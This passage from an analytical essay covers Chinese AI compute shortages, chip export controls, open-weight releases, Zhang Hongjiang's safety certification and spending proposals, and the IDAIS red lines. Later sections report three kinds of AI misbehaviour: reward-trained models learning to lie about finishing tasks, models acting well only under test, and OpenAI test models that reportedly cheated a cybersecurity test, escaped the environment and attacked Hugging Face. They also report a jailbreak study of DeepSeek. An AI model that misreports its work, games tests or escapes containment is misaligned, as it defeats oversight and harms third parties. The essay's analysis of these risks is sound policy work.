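The ratio is smaller for spending. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) puts Chinese investment at less than a quarter of the $300 billion Zhang gave for the Americans. McGuire finds that US cloud companies invest seven times as much as Chinese ones. But the chip shortage is partly why Chinese companies spend less. Tencent invested 79.2 billion yuan (about $11 billion) in 2025, only 3 per cent more than the year before and less than it had planned. Its president, Martin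 Lau, told investors that the company wanted to buy chips but for a long time couldn't get them.

### What Chinese developers say they lack

Lin was speaking at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates much of the discussion. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of computing into research for the next generation of models, while his own side used the vast majority of its computing just to meet its delivery commitments. The gap in research computing is therefore larger than the gap in total computing. For example, if an American company has ten times as much computing as a Chinese one and devotes half of it to research, while the Chinese company devotes a tenth, the American researchers have fifty times as much.

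Lin saw some advantage in being poor. He thought rich developers waste GPUs on training runs that turn out to be useless, whereas poor ones have to fit their algorithms closely to their machines. He also wondered whether Chinese teams could design the next generation of models and chips together.

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said the two main bottlenecks in hardware were software and production capacity, especially in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. But he thought a bigger problem was that too few people in China take risks on unproven ideas. He said that once somebody has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can do it better with very few GPUs. Zhang made a similar point in 2024, when he said China had to move from following to breakthroughs. Lin's account suggests that the hardware and risk-taking problems are connected, since researchers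 with no spare chips have good reason to stick to projects they know will work.

The shortage continued into the summer. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said in June that the company had never had quite enough computing power and that supply was still limiting a surge in use. Tencent invested 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter, equal to 40 per cent of its total for 2025. At the Shanghai exhibition where Huawei showed its new machine, an executive of the chipmaker Moore Threads compared the demand to that for cement during a railway boom.

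The rule on overseas data centres could make things worse. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to those centres.

Tencent's accounts support its complaint about the chip shortage, and DeepSeek made the same complaint in a technical paper, though all these companies would benefit from a better supply of chips and a shortage is a convenient excuse for weak results. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has been more optimistic. Caixin's *Huawei Founder Says U.S. Chip Ban Won't Hold China Back* (2025) reports his view that China can compete because of its energy supply, its telecommunications networks and the quick adoption of AI in its factories. Huawei sells the main alternative to Nvidia's chips, so Ren has a commercial interest too. Plentiful electricity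 makes it cheaper to run many inefficient chips, but manufacturers still have to produce them.

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Some critics think the controls will backfire. A commentary from Harvard Kennedy School argues that the controls gave Chinese companies an urgent reason to build their own hardware and software. Before 2022, Chinese suppliers had less than 10 per cent of the country's market for AI chips and Nvidia had about 90 per cent. In May 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share had dropped to 50 per cent.

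The controls are only one cause of this. The Chinese government had already identified hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, and Nvidia's share would have fallen anyway once the US stopped it from selling its best products. Still, a customer who can't rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to accept a worse chip, and Chinese chipmakers need such customers to improve.

Blablová and Rahman describe Huawei's software as prone to bugs and crashes, and say that many Chinese teams use its chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Manufacturing is a bigger problem. They report that fewer than half of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, work, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. The export control on high-bandwidth memory also seems to limit production. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce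 as many as 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in 2025, but had enough of this memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so 1.5 million would have been enough for about 750,000 chips.

Chinese companies are still developing their own AI hardware. In September 2026, Alibaba's chip subsidiary announced a new chip for both training and inference (Wu, 2026, *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*). According to DIGITIMES's *China's next AI frontier is silicon, not smarter models* (2026), competition is moving from whose model is best to whose model can run at scale on Chinese chips. Manufacturers are also competing with whole systems, roughly as Zhang recommended in December 2025. The server maker Sugon, for example, has exhibited a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips.

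The controls may well hold back Chinese AI now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later. McGuire, who cares most about the near term, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He thought China's block on H20 imports was almost certainly a negotiating tactic and, if not, a failure to understand its own shortage. He doesn't consider that the government might have understood the shortage and accepted it for a while to guarantee its own chipmakers a market. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that the controls still work narrowly, but that Chinese companies have now adapted to them, so tightening them further would achieve less while costing American firms revenue.

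Zhipu's shares rose 37 per cent in July 2026 amid reports that it had completed a 1-gigawatt computing centre using only Chinese chips (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). A centre of that size is the kind of large single site that Zhang had called for, and could power between 500,000 and a million data-centre GPUs. McGuire's middle forecast was that Huawei would produce one million chips in 2026, so a full site might need at least half of that output. Either Chinese factories are producing far more chips than he forecast, or the centre has power but still lacks many of its chips.

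## Open-source models, safety checks and cooperation between rivals

Chinese developers are short of chips, yet most of them give away the models they train. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, says in China Services Info's *China leads global AI development with its open weight models* that developers who release a model's weights are really sharing the computing power, and even the electricity, used to train it. Zhang also supported open source at the March 2024 panel, but for a different reason and on two conditions.

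In Bit Wise's translation, Zhang called open source an important tool "in the exploration phase". He said AI researchers still had many problems to solve in methods and network design, and open source helped them discuss and evaluate each other's work. He was agreeing with Xue Lan, who had just praised a division of labour in which basic research is open and finished products are closed. Zhang's argument therefore suits a young field best. He didn't say whether companies should keep publishing weights once their models become products, as many now have.

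Zhou then asked about the risks. Zhang said that open and closed models both have safety problems, but open ones are "easier for us to verify and review". His conditions were that any model released in future should pass a safety certification and that safety research should get more money.

Li Hang, citing the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum, gave a less flattering account of why companies open their models. In this account, the best company will never do it, the second-best won't if it wants to catch the first, and the third or fourth might do it to gain ground. Li cited OpenAI and Anthropic as closed and Meta and Amazon as open. This doesn't contradict Zhang, since researchers can study an open model whatever its developer's motives, but it suggests that openness is temporary. If Li is right, a Chinese company that takes the lead will stop publishing its weights, and outsiders will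 find its models harder to check when those models matter most.

Xue thought that people who intend harm will find a way with either open or closed models, as they could with biotechnology, and that what matters is a system of rules to stop them. That is true, but it ignores how much easier one way may be than another. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault on its own servers, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, and anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. Zhang's certification would come before release, the last point at which anyone can prevent this. It would also have to be stricter for an open model, because examiners would need to assess how dangerous the model is without its safeguards.

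### What a certificate could show

An examiner who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines as often as they like, without the developer watching. They can make sure the version they test doesn't change, look at its internal activity as it answers, and retrain it to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. A closed developer can give a trusted examiner the same access in private, but when the weights are open, the developer doesn't get to choose the examiners.

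The weights are much less informative to read than to run. Researchers can't work out from billions of numbers everything that a model might do. Most checking therefore consists of giving the model tasks and looking at the results, which has a statistical limit. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

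A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If it answers a million requests a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use, and a malicious user looks for requests that the examiners didn't think of.

A model might also behave well only because it is being tested. Zhang raised a related problem in December 2025, when he told Zhao that his own safety work focused on preventing models from learning to deceive. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding good results. According to zhangxinyue's report, Zhang warned that models which learn to optimise for rewards may "develop lying behaviors". For example, a model rewarded for reporting that a task is finished may learn to report this when it isn't true. A certificate for such a model would be unreliable unless the examiners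 could detect the deception.

Certification would still add a mandatory check before release, against a fixed standard, by a certifier with the power to refuse. Publishing a model's weights lets people check it but doesn't oblige anyone to do so, and by the time they find a fault, copies are already in use. Zhang didn't say who should certify models, what the tests should be, or whether a student's small model would need a certificate too. That same month, some Chinese experts took the opposite approach in an informal proposal for an AI law, which would have exempted some open-source models from many of its requirements.

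China already has part of such a system. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, discusses Chinese regulations that require testing before deployment and labels on AI-generated content. How close this comes to Zhang's idea depends on what the tests cover, because a model could pass a test for forbidden content and still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

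### How much to spend on safety

Zhang based his figure for AI safety spending on a comparison with nuclear power. He had heard at a closed-door meeting that 95 per cent of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes on safety, which surprised him, though he believed it. He asked whether 10 or 15 per cent of spending on AI, which "may also lead to human extinction", shouldn't go on safety too.

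He named neither the speaker nor a source, so there is no study to check and the 95 per cent figure is best treated as hearsay. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as safety. Control rods shut down a reactor in an emergency, but operators also use them to adjust its power in normal operation. Counting all such equipment as safety could produce a very high share, well above what a stricter definition would give.

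Zhang's conclusion would hold even if the true share were 40 per cent, because 10 per cent for AI would still look modest. The analogy has bigger problems. Nuclear engineers settled the basic physics decades ago, so they have less left to research apart from safety, while AI developers are still working out how to make their models capable. Engineers also broadly agree on which accidents to prevent, but AI researchers argue about what a catastrophic failure would look like. And some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could meet a 15 per cent target by relabelling existing work as safety.

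Nuclear companies pay for safety largely because regulators won't license a plant without it. If AI developers couldn't release a model without a certificate, they would have to spend whatever it took to pass, and nobody would need to set a percentage. Zhang proposed certification and funding separately, but certification might achieve much of what the funding proposal is meant to do.

Zhang had also just signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing earlier that month. It calls on AI developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, well above the 10 or 15 per cent Zhang suggested. Li and Xue signed the statement as well, and none of the three mentioned the larger figure at the panel. Perhaps Zhang thought the lower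 figure was an easier place to start with a general audience.

### Chinese open models in 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) calls the largest open-weight model to date. American companies use Chinese models mainly because they are cheap. Flo Crivello, founder of the AI assistant company Lindy, switched the company from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek in June and told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that this cut inference costs by 90 per cent. He thought Google and Meta would need three to six months to release equally good open models if China cut off access.

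Li's theory of motives still fits fairly well, because Chinese developers trail the American leaders and mostly publish their weights. But the state now has motives too. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Fortune (2025) that open releases help to build "soft power". *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Beijing was using open source to argue for its vision of global AI governance. In its latest five-year plan, the state promises to develop open-source systems, and China Electronics News (2026) reports official figures of more than 11 million users and 70,000 hosted models for the national-level open-source AI community. The number of hosted models is weak evidence of progress at the frontier, since anyone can upload a small variation on somebody else's model.

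Official testers outside China have mostly measured what these models can do. Kimi K3's lag in the British and American cybersecurity tests limits the harm it could do but doesn't show how well its safeguards work. CAISI did test safeguards in September 2025 and reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. This supports Zhang, because outsiders were able to check the model and the results showed that it needed checking. Later Chinese models may do better.

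The Chinese government has meanwhile been deciding how open its developers should be. In July the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open-weight ones, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Companies warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) describes growing speculation that regulators would stop open releases for safety reasons, until Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. That commitment is likely to last "for now", according to *Will China Keep Its AI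 Models Open Source?*.

The ministry published its draft on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and applies when a company deploys a model containing them overseas, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, and new exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

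So Beijing would leave alone the weights it can't recall and check new ones before they go abroad. The timing matches Zhang's certification, but the purpose is only partly the same. The ministry mentions misuse, including systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. But an export licence mainly protects China's technology and national security, and a model released only within China wouldn't need one. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, writing after Xi's speech, found it unclear whether the talk of restrictions came from worry about uncontrollable AI or about losing know-how.

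### The red lines

The Beijing dialogue took place on 10 and 11 March 2024, with Zhang's institute BAAI as a host. The statement proposes five red lines, and says that the list isn't complete:

- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- None should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
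- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

Three months later Zhang told the Financial Times that "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans". This goes further than the statement, whose fifth line covers only deception about the other four. Zhang's version would be hard to enforce literally, since any system that can write fiction or play poker has some ability to deceive people. The statement's narrower version is more practical, and it protects the testing that all the other lines depend on.

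To enforce the lines, the signatories want governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules inadequate. This is the clearest link between competition and governance in anything Zhang has endorsed, because companies could compete for customers everywhere only if their governments held them to common rules. Developers would also have to show that their systems won't cross a line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which Zhang signed in Venice that September, repeats the demand that frontier developers prove this to their own authorities.

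The Beijing statement is harder to reconcile with open source. It calls for governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" and to prevent the spread of the most dangerous technologies. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government has few such levers left. Anyone who supports both the statement and open release, as Zhang does, must rely on checks before release to catch dangerous models.

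Closed models can also cause trouble. Cheng (2026) reports in *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* that in July 2026 OpenAI test models cheated in a cybersecurity test, escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Whether they crossed the fourth red line depends on how much harm they did. This is a weakness in the wording, because a system has the dangerous ability before anyone can measure the harm. Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 helped to analyse and contain the attack. Cheng writes for a Chinese state newspaper that is keen to promote such models, but the case shows that defenders benefit from open weights too.

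Scientists signed the statement, which binds no government. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the proposal. An essay on the website of Tsinghua University's CISS is more pessimistic about such events, saying that experts identify shared risks and sign declarations, but the world goes back to competing as soon as the panels end.

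### Do chip controls help or harm safety?

Zhang's remarks at the panel, the red lines statement and zhangxinyue's report of his December 2025 conversation don't connect US chip controls with safety. He called for international collaboration in the Financial Times, but that doesn't show he thinks the controls make AI more dangerous by souring relations. The arguments below are other people's or follow from the evidence, and are not Zhang's.

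Supporters of the export controls can argue that they give the US more time, but that time is useful for safety only if American developers agree to slow down together or their government makes them. AsiaOne credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. A country that is seven months ahead could spend two months on extra safety tests and still be first. However, no single company holds the American lead. If OpenAI stops for two months, Anthropic can overtake it, however far behind DeepSeek is.

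Chips also offer a way to enforce an agreement. A data centre with 100,000 processors is much easier to find than a copied file, and the statement's compute thresholds would work only if governments knew who was doing the large training runs. Limiting sales to China keeps more of that capacity where American regulators can see it. But it also encourages China to make its own chips, which American regulators will know far less about.

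The first argument against the controls is that they damage trust. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat who also signed the red lines statement, writes in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that geopolitical tensions "continue to cast a shadow over scientific collaboration". For example, the US put BAAI on the Entity List a year after it had hosted the dialogue. The listing doesn't forbid conversations with the institute's scientists, but it may discourage a cautious American laboratory from starting a joint project.

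A shortage of computing could do harm more directly. Lin Junyang says deliveries take most of Alibaba's computing, so safety research there would have to compete with everything else for the rest. Export controls could also lead to more open models if, as Li's account suggests, companies publish their weights because they are behind. Controls that keep Chinese companies behind would then give them a reason to keep publishing, which would mean more models that no regulator can withdraw. Those models would be weaker than they might have been with better chips, so it isn't clear whether the world would be safer.

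Cooperation between the US and China on AI seems possible despite the export controls. While the controls were in force, China set up a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees as a possible channel for work on catastrophic risks even as competition intensifies. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments established a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Without the controls, the two governments might have done more, or China might have had less reason to talk.

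Beijing has also made cooperation harder. Founders and senior researchers at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad if officials consider them strategically important, according to Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026). These are often the people whom foreign safety researchers would most need to meet.
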